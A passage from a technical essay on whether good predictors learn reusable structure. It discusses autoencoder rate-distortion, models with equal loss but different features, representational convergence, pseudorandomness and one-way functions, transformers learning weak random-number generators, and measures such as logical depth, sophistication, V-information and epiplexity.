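where H is the entropy of the pictures and I is the information that the code carries about them. The first holds because a decoder that knows the code still faces H − I of uncertainty, so its loss can't be lower than that. The second holds because R is I plus a relative entropy, which is never negative. The sum D + R is therefore at least H.

With unlimited networks, the sum can equal H for any rate from zero to H. If a picture has an entropy of 9,000 bits, the code might carry 3,000 of them and leave 6,000 to the decoder, or it might carry none and leave all 9,000, with the same score. A decoder that predicts each pixel from the earlier ones may be good enough not to need the code. Real networks have limits, so one division scores best, but which one depends on the relative strengths of the encoder and decoder.

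Alemi and colleagues tested this on data from a hidden switch that was in one position 70% of the time. After they added noise, each observation carried 0.5 nats of information about the switch. With the usual objective, the autoencoder matched the distribution of the data almost perfectly, but its code carried only 0.0002 nats. They then trained the same model to minimise distortion while keeping the rate near 0.5. The rate was 0.4999 nats, and the codes formed two clusters with about 70% and 30% of the probability, as in the true process. Dozens of random starting points gave essentially the same results. The model could represent the hidden switch, but the researchers had to set how much information its code kept, and they knew the right amount only because they had built the process.

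### Useful features that barely affect the score

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, studied autoencoders that minimise squared pixel error, which is equivalent to log loss if the model treats pixel errors as following a bell curve of fixed width. They split the variation in TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, into directions ranked by how much pixel variance each explains. A classifier that saw only the top directions, which explain 90% of the variance, reached 45% accuracy, while one that saw only the bottom directions, which explain 20%, reached 55%.

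Autoencoders learn the top directions first, because these reduce the error most, and learn the bottom ones exponentially more slowly. The features that best distinguish objects therefore tend to be learned last. In another test, autoencoders with the same reconstruction error had features that gave from 50% to almost 90% accuracy when used to sort photographs into ten categories. The better autoencoders had also trained on the category labels, so the test shows that an autoencoder can have both low error and good features, but not that training on reconstruction alone would produce such features.

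The mismatch was small for pictures without backgrounds and larger for more realistic photographs. Training the network to fill in hidden patches of a picture reduced the mismatch on difficult data sets, though the best patch size varied. Balestriero and LeCun prove that adding Gaussian noise to the input makes no difference in a linear version of the problem. Next-token prediction is more like filling in hidden patches than like plain reconstruction, because the model's input doesn't include the token it has to predict. The poor features of plain autoencoders are therefore only weak evidence about language models.

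### Equal loss in language models

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, compared language models on artificial text whose true probabilities they could calculate. In one experiment, they trained transformers to predict a hidden word in each sentence generated by a random grammar. They then tested the transformers' features by training linear probes to identify grammatical categories.

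| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The adversarial training added an objective designed to worsen the features without raising the loss. The "lookup table" is a hypothetical model whose internal vectors are the correct probabilities for the hidden word. It has the lowest possible loss but the worst features. An ordinary network's vectors presumably also contain intermediate results from computing its prediction, which the probe can use.

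Larger networks also had better features than smaller ones with almost the same loss, and features kept improving after the loss levelled off. The loss can't explain these differences, and Liu and colleagues attribute them to the training algorithm, which they say favoured the networks with better features.

Many settings of the weights give the minimum loss. Gradient descent estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of text. Even a perfect model can't predict text with certainty, so these estimates keep fluctuating after the loss reaches its minimum. The fluctuations are larger in directions where the loss curves more steeply. Liu and colleagues prove, for a simple version of gradient descent, that this makes the weights drift towards flatter minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. On a third task, the ordinary network had less than half the curvature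 of the adversarial one and an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 50.2% for the adversarial network.

In one artificial language, they prove that choosing the flattest solution yields a general rule. Each sentence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the network has to fill in a hidden one. One solution uses two neurons to count the difference between the two kinds. Another uses many neurons with random weights, whose contributions largely cancel out. Both solutions always fill in the right bracket, but small changes to the weights upset the cancellation, so the second solution is less flat. The flattest solution counts brackets, and with a retrained output layer it can also count them in unbalanced strings. Both solutions have the same log loss, so the preference for the reusable one comes from the training algorithm.

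Later work found similar effects in more realistic models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, note that pretraining minimises the average loss over sources such as web text, code and mathematics. Two models can have the same average loss even if one has weights near the best ones for each source and the other has weights far from all of them. Their optimiser, Nexus, favours updates that help several sources at once. On a model with 3 billion parameters, it left the pretraining loss nearly unchanged but improved accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by up to 15%. Loss on other kinds of text fell by 0.012, so the models trained with and without Nexus did not predict all text equally well. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. Models with lower pretraining loss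 usually did better after further training, but in some groups a model with lower loss did worse.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give effectively the same output for every input but work very differently inside. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every position draws a picture. Researchers can draw each internal neuron's activity the same way.

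The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. They chose their favourites from a set of 15, and a program mutated the networks that produced them to make the next generation. One line of breeding led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a second network, with an equivalent architecture, to reproduce that picture.

In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two halves of the picture are built from unrelated patterns and match only in the last layer. Changing one of its weights distorts the picture in ways that make no sense. Kumar and colleagues call such a representation fractured, because separate mechanisms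 do what one could do, and entangled, because those mechanisms interfere with each other.

The training error compares only colours, so it does not reward drawing both halves with the same part of the network. The visitors who bred the other network probably kept choosing pictures whose mutations gave interesting variations, and orderly networks produce more of these. The evidence comes from three pictures, though, and nobody has shown that large models are fractured to the same extent.

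Kumar and colleagues suggest that language models may have the same problem. GPT-3 (2020) correctly counted three pencils, two pens and four erasers as nine things in all three trials. With three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten every time. They accept that such errors fade in larger models, but argue that, as the skull shows, perfect behaviour doesn't rule out a fractured mechanism. That is true, but it also means that good behaviour isn't evidence for or against their hypothesis, so testing it requires examining the model's internals.

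Gradient descent doesn't always produce fractured networks, at least when the data divide neatly into independent parts. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports on transformers that learned to predict data from several independent hidden processes. The networks represented each process separately, even when they had ample room to represent every combination jointly. For five processes with three states each, tracking them separately takes only ten numbers, while tracking the joint probabilities of all 243 combinations takes 242.

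### Do good models converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the internal features of good models increasingly resemble each other, which we would not expect if training left those features to chance. They hypothesize that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Their main test uses 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they find the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly, and for its caption, the ten others that a language model represents most similarly. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, and chance would give about 0.01. Scores rose roughly linearly as the language models' bits per byte fell, but the highest was only 0.16 out of 1. Among 78 vision models, those that did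 well on more tasks also had more similar representations.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why networks might share a representation. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Second, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation. Third, networks favour simple solutions, and larger networks favour them more strongly. The third would be a reason, other than their scores, for good predictors to share a representation.

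Tests in 2026 have narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that some similarity scores rise by chance in wider networks, and that searching for the best match among all pairs of layers inflates the scores further in deeper networks. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions and measured how far the real scores exceeded the shuffled ones. After the correction, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares all the similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. This suggests that as models improve, their representations become more alike in which items are close, but not in how far apart items are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction for the search over layers can itself remove a trend, so it remains unclear whether models converge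 more broadly.

Ten neighbours among 1,024 is also a coarse test. In a small collection, the nearest match to a car may be any other car, but in a large one a vision model may pick a car in the same pose and a language model a caption about the same make. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The overlap between vision and language stayed stable when the neighbourhood was always 1% of the collection, so the two kinds of model do share broad categories. Longer captions increased the overlap only up to 100 to 250 words. When Koepke and colleagues measured ability with reasoning benchmarks, recent language models fell short of the trend that Huh and colleagues had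 found, but the trend partly continued on tests closer to text prediction.

Some of the similarity between models may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes much of the similarity to their shared architecture. However, *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) finds that models of molecules, materials and proteins become more alike as they improve, despite differences in their inputs and training tasks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on what the models are converging to.

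The kind of data seems to matter a great deal. Given the same captions, six language models in Koepke and colleagues' study agreed closely even on fine distinctions within a category, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This fits the minimal requirement for accurate prediction, which is that a predictor needs to distinguish only what affects the rest of its own data. A car's pose affects thousands of pixels but seldom changes the next word of a caption.

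## Pseudorandomness: regularities a bounded predictor cannot find

Premise 4 assumes that real systems come close enough to an ideal predictor for premise 3 to apply to them. Cryptography is a severe test of this assumption, because cryptographers design sources whose data follow a short, exact rule that nobody can find in a reasonable time. If these designs work, no practical predictor will do better than random guessing, even though the source is simple and the data unlimited.

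### Functions that are hard to undo

A computer can multiply two 1,000-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows how to recover such primes from their product with an ordinary computer in a human lifetime. Multiplication is therefore a candidate one-way function. A function f is one-way if a fast program can compute f(x), but every fast program given f(x) for a random x has a negligible chance of finding any input with that output. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n. "Negligible" means that, as n grows, the chance eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every constant c.

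A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can tell from coin tosses. A test is any program that reads a string and answers yes or no. Its advantage is the difference between its chances of answering yes on generated and on random strings, and this must be negligible for every fast test. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program. If it ran noticeably slower with generated numbers than with truly random ones, timing it would be a test that tells them apart. The paper also describes how JAX, a machine learning library, makes its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

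Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. A generator is itself a one-way function, because a fast program that could invert it could also distinguish its output from random strings, most of which have no seed. Conversely, Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby showed how to build a generator from any one-way function.

Nobody has proved that either exists. A proof would show that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Even P ≠ NP might not be enough to guarantee that they exist, since the hard cases could be too rare for cryptography, or common but of no use to it. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, a survey from October 2026, treats these possibilities as open. The results below that rely on one-way functions are therefore conditional, though much everyday encryption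 relies on the same assumption.

### From a test to a predictor

In 1982 Andrew Yao proved that a generator passes every fast test exactly when no fast program can predict its next bit noticeably better than chance. One direction is easy to prove, because a good predictor can be turned into a test that accepts a string when the prediction is right, which happens only half the time on random strings.

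For the other half, suppose a fast test outputs yes on 60% of generated strings of n bits and on 50% of random ones. Let Hⱼ be a hybrid string whose first j bits come from the generator and whose remaining bits are coin tosses, so H₀ is completely random and Hₙ is completely generated. The probability pⱼ that the test outputs yes on Hⱼ rises by 0.1 from H₀ to Hₙ, an average of 0.1/n per step.

To predict bit j from the bits before it, toss a coin for a guess g, fill the remaining places with more coin tosses, and run the test on the result. If the answer is yes, predict g. If it is no, predict the opposite. The tested string is an example of Hⱼ₋₁. Half the time g is the true bit and the chance of a yes is pⱼ. Otherwise g is wrong, and we can call the chance of a yes q. So pⱼ₋₁ = (pⱼ + q)/2, and

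chance of a right prediction = ½pⱼ + ½(1 − q) = ½ + pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁.

At a randomly chosen position, the predictor is therefore right with probability ½ + 0.1/n. For a million bits, its advantage over guessing is one in ten million. This is tiny but not negligible in the technical sense, because dividing a noticeable advantage by n can't make it negligible.

### A million bits from a 256-bit seed

Suppose G turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The seed and the program for G are a short description of the string. A predictor with unlimited time could mix 2²⁵⁶ forecasters, one for each seed. By the mixture bound, its total log loss would be at most 256 bits. But 2²⁵⁶ is about 10⁷⁷, so nobody can run this mixture.

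A fast predictor loses nearly a million bits on average on a generated million-bit string. Any such predictor gives a test, which a string passes if the predictor's total loss on it is at least t bits below a million. Because probabilities sum to 1, at most a fraction 2^(−t) of all million-bit strings can pass. If ε is the largest advantage of any such test, at most a fraction 2^(−t) + ε of generated strings can pass. Summing this bound over all values of t shows that the predictor's average loss on generated strings is less than 2 bits plus ε times a million below the full million. Finzi and colleagues prove the same bound, which in their terms means that the string's time-bounded entropy is almost its full length.

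Ben's forecast of one half is therefore as good as any fast predictor's, to within a couple of bits, and it encodes nothing about G. More data doesn't help, and neither does a larger network, unless its size grows faster than any power of the seed's length. Premise 4 fails completely for this source, although Solomonoff's theorem still guarantees that the ideal predictor would converge.

### Putting the seed last

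Limited computation also weakens premise 1. Suppose a string consists of the million bits of G(s) followed by the 256-bit seed s. A compressor can read the seed, run G on it, check that the output matches the first million bits, and send only s, plus one bit to mark strings of this form. A fast predictor that reads from left to right reaches the seed only after the first million bits, which appear random to it, so encoding them with its predictions takes about a million bits.

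| String | Fast compressor | Fast left-to-right predictor | Predictor with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(s) alone | about 1,000,000 bits | about 1,000,000 bits | at most 256 bits |
| G(s), then s | about 256 bits | about 1,000,000 bits | 256 bits |
| s, then G(s) | about 256 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |

With the seed first, the predictor pays for 256 random bits and can calculate the rest, so the gap disappears.

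To turn a compressor into an exact forecaster, we have to add up the probabilities of every text that could follow. Here that means running through all the seeds, which a bounded predictor cannot do. Compressing the text so far with each candidate for the next bit is a shortcut, but it doesn't work either, because a compressor without the seed cannot shorten either version.

Prediction still gives compression when computation is limited. Arithmetic coding needs only one forecast per symbol, so a fast predictor always gives a fast compressor. If the predictor estimates its probabilities by random sampling, however, the encoder and decoder might get slightly different numbers and go out of sync. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* describes a fix in which both add the same small shift to each estimate and then round it. With high probability the rounded numbers agree, and the only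 extra information to send is the shift.

Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues (2024), in *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension*, study this asymmetry for infinite sequences. They compare the information rate implied by a fast gambler's winnings with the length, per bit of the sequence, of the shortest description that a fast program can decode. Only decoding has to be fast, so a short description counts even if nobody can find it. The gambler's rate is always at least as high as the description's. The two are equal for every sequence if time is unlimited, and also if the only limit is memory that grows polynomially with length. But if one-way functions exist, there are sequences for which the gambler's rate is almost one bit per bit and the description's is almost zero. Conversely, a gap of this kind on sequences that a fast program can sample from short seeds would imply that a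 slightly weaker type of one-way function exists.

Prediction and compression become equivalent again if the compressor must work on short blocks. Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima proved in 2026 that a source allows fast symbol-by-symbol prediction exactly when short blocks of its output have short descriptions given the earlier blocks. These descriptions must be fast to decode, and their total length must be close to the entropy. The output of G fails this condition because a description of a 20-bit block can't include a 256-bit seed without becoming longer than the block. The result needs no assumption about one-way functions, but so far it covers only a fixed level of accuracy, not errors that shrink as the data grow.

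### The same data in two orders

For an exact forecaster, the order of the data makes no difference. The total loss on x followed by y equals the total loss on y followed by x, because both equal −log₂ of the probability of the pair. Finzi and colleagues prove that this fails for fast predictors if f is a one-way permutation, a one-way function that matches the n-bit strings one to one with each other. Let x be random and y = f(x). Then, for any constant c and all large enough n, the losses of the best fast models satisfy

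loss(y) + loss(x given y) > loss(x) + loss(y given x) + c log₂ n.

In the easy order, x takes n bits and y takes almost none, since the model can calculate y from x. In the hard order, y also takes n bits, because f is a permutation, so y is as random as x. Suppose a fast model predicts x from y with an average loss of L bits. A program that samples a guess from the model's distribution finds x with probability at least 2^(−L), because the average of 2^(−loss) is at least 2^(−average loss). If L were c log₂ n for some constant c, this probability would be at least n^(−c), and f would not be one-way. If no fast program can invert f with probability above 2^(−100), the hard order takes about 100 more bits than the easy one.

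The dependence on order is tied to cryptography. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) proves that one-way functions would not exist if a version of order-independence held on average for descriptions that a fast randomised program can decode.

Finzi and colleagues also looked for such a gap in a trained network. They used rule 30, which updates a row of zeros and ones by setting each cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. Researchers believe rule 30 is hard to run backwards. A transformer's loss reached the entropy when the task was to predict the row after eight steps from the starting row. When the task was to recover the starting row from the later one, the loss stayed above the entropy at every row length they report.

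The experiment shows that this network learned the forward calculation in training but not the backward one. The backward calculation is still feasible. After eight steps, each cell depends on only 17 starting cells, so an ordinary program can recover a starting row by moving along the output and tracking which of the 65,536 possible 16-cell windows still fit.

### Rules that no fast learner can learn

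In all these cases the predictor might know G. Learning is harder because the rule itself is unknown. One can build a pseudorandom function from a generator. This is a fast function with a secret key whose answers look like those of a random function. Suppose a fast learner sees many inputs with their answers and then predicts the function's answer to a new input slightly better than chance. On a truly random function, the learner would be right half the time, because the new answer is independent of the earlier ones. The learner's success would therefore distinguish the pseudorandom function from a random one, so no such learner can exist if one-way functions exist.

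This holds even when the inputs are random and the learner's hypothesis can take any form. In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant had proved similar results for much simpler classes of rules, including finite automata and shallow networks of threshold units. A fast general method for learning any of these classes would break the RSA cryptosystem. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies the argument to a single threshold unit that writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Such a unit can carry out any fast computation, so if one-way functions exist, no fast learner can learn all such units from inputs and final answers alone.

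A source can be hard to learn to predict even if its mechanism is very small. Suppose a source prints 1,000 random bits and then a check bit, over and over. The check bit is 1 if a secret set of positions contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise, but the source flips it one time in ten. A machine with about 2,000 states can produce these data, since it only has to track its position and whether the count so far is odd. Without the flips, a learner could find the secret set from about 1,000 blocks by solving linear equations. About 2,000 blocks contain enough information to identify the set even with the flips, but the best known general methods take time that grows almost exponentially with the number of positions. Computer scientists call this the noisy parity problem.

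A forecaster who knows the secret set loses 0.47 bits on each check bit, and one who doesn't loses 1 bit. Averaged over the whole block, the difference is 0.0005 bits per symbol. The earlier argument for reusable parts was that limits on size and data favour compact rules. Here a compact rule exists and the data are enough to identify it, but no known method can find it in a reasonable time, and missing it barely raises the average loss.

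### If one-way functions don't exist

The results so far show that one-way functions rule out good general-purpose prediction. Conversely, if no one-way functions exist, good prediction is possible on average.

Impagliazzo and Levin proved in 1990 that a task called universal extrapolation is feasible exactly when one-way functions don't exist. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) defines the task as taking the output of a fast random program and drawing, almost evenly, from all the sequences of coin tosses that could have produced it. Anyone who can do this can predict how a record continues by drawing coin tosses consistent with its start and running the program on them. If the record came from a pseudorandom generator, the recovered tosses would be the seed.

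Liu and Pass connected the question to compression in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020). They proved that one-way functions, which secure cryptography requires, exist if and only if it is hard to compute the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a given time. Hard here means that every fast program fails on a noticeable share of random strings.

Neither result alone covers a learner who doesn't know which program produced the data. Hirahara and Nanashima addressed that case in 2023, showing that if one-way functions don't exist, even in a weakened form, a fast learner can learn any source that a fast random process might plausibly have picked, without being told which one. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* explains that the method is a time-limited relative of Solomonoff's mixture. The method's running time can still grow enormously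 on sources whose short descriptions take very long to unpack.

If such a learner existed, premise 4 would be much better supported, but secure encryption of the usual kind would be impossible. According to the survey, machine learning's practical success is not evidence that such a learner exists. The theorems concern learners that must work for every small circuit, and nobody has shown that neural networks can do that.

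### Transformers against weak generators

Many random-number generators in ordinary software are built for speed and have no cryptographic guarantee. A linear congruential generator, one of the simplest, multiplies the last number by a, adds c, and keeps the remainder after division by m:

xₜ₊₁ = (a xₜ + c) mod m.

With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a starting value of 1, the output is 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, and then it repeats. The numbers look disordered, but odd and even ones alternate, so the last binary digit repeats every two steps. The last two binary digits repeat every four steps, and the last three every eight.

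*(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) trained transformers on such sequences and tested them on new values of a and c. With m fixed, they learned to predict generators with moduli up to 2³², or about 4 billion. When m was also new, they succeeded with moduli up to 2¹⁶. The number of terms they needed for accurate prediction grew more slowly than m. The researchers worked out from the networks' embedding layers and attention patterns that the networks had learned to factorise the modulus and represent each number digit by digit, which lets them use short cycles like those above. The same procedure works for multipliers the network has never seen, so it is much more like a general method than a stored list of sequences.

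Permuted congruential generators are harder to predict. They hide the congruential sequence and output a scrambled version, after shifting, rotating and combining its bits and discarding some. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained networks with up to 50 million parameters on up to 5 billion tokens from several such generators. The networks made nearly perfect predictions on new sequences with moduli up to 2²², including in tasks that no published conventional attack had solved. A single network could also learn several types of generator at once.

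In their experiments, the number of terms needed for near-perfect prediction grew in proportion to √m, which is about 2,000 when m = 2²². The default generator in the numerical library NumPy has a 128-bit state, and the square root of 2¹²⁸ is about 2 × 10¹⁹. If the trend continued, a network would have to read more numbers than any context could hold. So gradient descent can find a hidden rule that looks like noise to people, but these experiments give no reason to think it could find one behind a strong generator.

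### How much natural data is like this?

The existence of one-way functions doesn't imply that ordinary data contain much hidden structure of this kind, since nobody designed the weather or English grammar to conceal patterns. But some of language models' training text does contain it. Finzi and colleagues mention configuration files full of hashes (fixed-length fingerprints that software computes from files) and randomly generated access keys.

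A predictor that can't work out a 256-bit hash incurs a loss of about 256 bits on it, as much as on about 230 ordinary tokens at the 1.10 bits per token that OpenAI reported for its own code. If the hash comes after the file, a laptop could compute it in an instant. But the standard SHA-256 method takes 64 rounds of mixing for every 64 bytes of the file, and a transformer has only a fixed number of layers in which to do this before it must predict the hash. If the hash comes before the file, even a transformer with unlimited layers could make little practical use of it, because it would have to test candidate files until one matched.

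A particular network may therefore be unable to find a regularity even when it isn't cryptographically hidden. Finzi and colleagues suggest that smaller differences in computing power may also matter in machine learning. One of their examples is the difference between running times that grow with the square or cube of the input's length and those that grow with higher powers. The other is the difference between a fixed number of layers and reasoning that a model can extend by writing out steps.

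Natural text provides some indirect evidence. Finzi and colleagues cite several studies in which models predicted English better from left to right than in reverse. Exact forecasters would have the same total loss in both directions, so at least some of these models missed regularities in the reversed text. The reverse task may require more computation, or the architecture and training may simply have suited left-to-right prediction better. There is a similar difference between two orderings of chess records.

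We can't measure the total amount of such structure from the data alone. If part of a text is pseudorandom to every fast program, every fast analysis of it will find only noise, and only someone who knows how the text was made can tell that it has structure. So when a model's loss levels off, we can't tell how much of the remaining loss is due to chance and how much is due to rules that would take too long to find.

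## Measuring structure separately from randomness

A model's final loss doesn't show how much the model has learned. A model trained on coin flips stays at 1 bit per symbol and learns nothing, while a language model can end at a similar loss after learning a great deal. To find out how much can be learned from some data, we need a measure that leaves out the noise.

Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity both count randomness along with structure. Four strings illustrate this: a million zeros, a million fair coin flips, the first million digits of pi, and a million bits from a pseudorandom generator with a random 256-bit seed. The coin flips have the highest value on both measures, about a million bits, although there is nothing to learn from them. The zeros and the digits of pi have an entropy of 0, because each source can produce only one string, and their Kolmogorov complexity is low because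 short programs can print them. The generator's output has an entropy of 256 bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity is higher only by the length of the generator's program.

A measure of structure should be low for all four strings, including the digits of pi, which follow from a single formula. It should be high for some other strings, such as the text of a library of English books.

### Logical depth

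In 1988 Charles Bennett proposed measuring the computation needed to produce an object instead of the length of its description. One of his examples was an almanac that lists the positions of the moon and planets for a century. It contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but its owner doesn't have to do the calculations.

The logical depth of a string is the running time of the fastest program that prints it, counting only programs close to the shortest possible length. In the simplest version, the program may be at most s bits longer than the shortest one. Bennett's final version allows any program that can't be compressed by more than s bits. All four strings are shallow, because each has a near-shortest program that prints it quickly. A loop prints the zeros, and a near-shortest program for the coin flips contains them. The generator is fast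 by design, and an ordinary computer can calculate a million digits of pi in seconds.

Bennett's slow-growth law states that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow string into a deep one, so producing depth almost always takes a long computation. Suppose an incompressible program p prints x quickly, and a program q quickly turns x into y. Running p and then q prints y quickly, so y is shallow too, unless the combined program is much more compressible than p alone. If coin tosses determine the bits of q, the chance that the combined program can be compressed by k more bits than p is at most about 2^(−k).

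However, depth measures how long a string takes to produce, even when the computation is useless and a reader can learn little from the result. Suppose somebody repeatedly applies a secure hash function to its own output and writes down every billionth result until there are a million bits. A short program can reproduce this string, but only by repeating trillions of steps. As far as anyone knows, a fast program would have to store the string. The string is therefore deep, but a reader with limited time sees only noise.

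### Sophistication

Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in the same year, is the length of the model part of a near-shortest two-part description. In one version, the model is a set S of strings that includes x. The first part describes S in K(S) bits, and the second gives x's position in a list of S's members, which takes log₂|S| bits. S must capture all of x's regularities, so no description of x given S can be much shorter than log₂|S| bits. The sophistication of x is the smallest K(S) among the sets that meet this condition.

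The four strings also score low on this measure. The coin flips are a typical member of the set of all million-bit strings, and the generator's output is a typical member of the set of its 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. Short programs describe both sets. For zeros and pi, the set can contain just the string itself.

Highly sophisticated strings exist, but nobody can prove that a particular string is one. Finzi and colleagues derive this from Gregory Chaitin's theorem that no sound formal system can prove that a specific string's Kolmogorov complexity exceeds a certain limit. Otherwise, a short program could search for such a proof and print the string, which is much the same reason that no program can compute K. A highly sophisticated string also has high Kolmogorov complexity, so the same limit applies. On typical machines the limit is a few thousand bits, while the largest AI models are terabytes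 in size.

*On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (Epstein, 2024) argues that highly sophisticated strings don't occur in nature. Suppose the shortest program for x has n bits. We run all programs of up to n bits in parallel and list each string when a program first prints it. If x appears in the first half of the list, we can use that half as the model. It takes very few bits to describe, and x's position in it takes almost n bits, so x has a near-shortest two-part description with almost no model. If x appears later, we can use a smaller block of the list, which takes slightly more bits to describe. The model becomes long only if x appears after nearly all the programs that ever halt have done so.

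Anyone who had such an x could work out which programs halt by running them all until x appeared. No computer can solve that problem in general. Epstein also relies on Leonid Levin's Independence Postulate. Under this postulate, a sequence with a short mathematical definition shares very little information with any sequence that short directions can locate in the physical world. The list of which programs halt has a short definition, so no string that anyone can find would contain much information about it. The postulate is an assumption about the physical world, but Epstein also cites theorems that a computer, even one that uses random coin tosses, has only a tiny chance of producing much information about halting from a simple start.

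The blocks in this argument group strings whose shortest programs finish at similar times, regardless of what the strings are about, so a novel and a table of planetary positions can belong to the same block. Epstein concludes that a two-part code can separate a model from noise only if we greatly restrict which models and encodings it may use.

A measure of structure that allows unlimited computing time also misses structure that people would recognise. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* gives the example of all the theorems that Lean, a program for checking proofs, would accept. A short program can generate them by checking every possible string, so by this measure mathematics has almost no structure.

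Simply adding a time limit to the definition of sophistication doesn't help, because every string then has low sophistication. Finzi and colleagues show that the model part can be a small interpreter, the same for every string, that runs any program it receives until the time is up. The second part can then be the shortest fast program for x.

### V-information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), Yilun Xu and colleagues put the limit on the predictor instead. Let V be a set of permitted predictors, for example all fast programs. The V-information that X carries about Y is

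(lowest average log loss on Y without X) − (lowest average log loss on Y with X),

where both terms allow only predictors in V. If V contains every possible predictor, this equals Shannon's mutual information.

Suppose someone encrypts a random yes or no, with a new public key and fresh random padding each time. Let Y be the answer and X the public key together with the encrypted message. X determines Y, so their mutual information is 1 bit. But if the encryption is secure, no fast predictor can guess Y from X noticeably better than chance, so the V-information is almost zero. Decrypting the message raises the V-information to 1 bit.

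In Shannon's theory, processing X cannot increase the information it carries about Y. Decryption obeys this rule because the public key determines the private key, although computing one from the other takes far too long. Processing X can increase V-information because it performs computations that the predictors in V cannot.

In each of the four strings, the first half has zero or nearly zero V-information about the second. For the generator's output, the mutual information between the halves is about 256 bits, because the first half almost certainly determines the seed, but no fast predictor can use this information.

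V-information measures how much X helps predict a chosen target, so it doesn't measure the total structure in a data set. Finzi and colleagues also object that it limits the time to run a predictor but not the time to find one. If the sender used the same key for every message, V would include a fast program with the private key built in. The V-information would then be 1 bit per message, although nobody could work out that program from the messages.

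### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

In January 2026 Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure that applies a time limit to the two-part code. Let X be a source of data and T a limit on running time. Consider every program P that can, within the limit, both generate samples and compute the probability it gives to any data. Choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is its expected log loss. For this best program, the length is the epiplexity of the source, S_T(X), and the expected log loss is its time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). X usually stands for a whole data set, so it can be worth spending bits on a regularity that recurs.

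The interpreter that made time-limited sophistication useless doesn't work here. To compute the probability of a string, it would have to add up the probabilities of all the inputs that print it, which takes too long.

Finzi and colleagues prove that the n-bit output of a pseudorandom generator has time-bounded entropy of nearly n and nearly constant epiplexity. The entropy result is the earlier bound on log loss, which is at least n − 2 − nε for any fast predictor, where ε is the largest advantage of any fast test. The epiplexity result follows from this bound. A program of some small length c can always treat the data as coin flips, so epiplexity and time-bounded entropy together are at most n + c. Subtracting the entropy bound leaves at most c + 2 + nε bits for the epiplexity.

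| Source | Entropy | Kolmogorov complexity | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | very low | about 0 | very low |
| Coin flips | 1,000,000 bits | about 1,000,000 bits | about 1,000,000 bits | very low |
| Digits of pi | 0 | very low | about 0 | very low |
| Generator's output | 256 bits | 256 bits plus the generator's program | about 1,000,000 bits | very low |

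The entries for pi apply only if the time limit is long enough to calculate the digits. Time-bounded entropy is the only measure that groups the generator's output with the coin flips, which is the correct grouping for anyone who doesn't have the seed.

The definition works better for sources than for single strings. If X is one fixed record of a million coin flips, a program can either treat it as random or store it. The total is about a million bits either way, but nearly all of it counts as entropy if the program treats the record as random, and as epiplexity if the program stores it.

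### Estimating epiplexity from training runs

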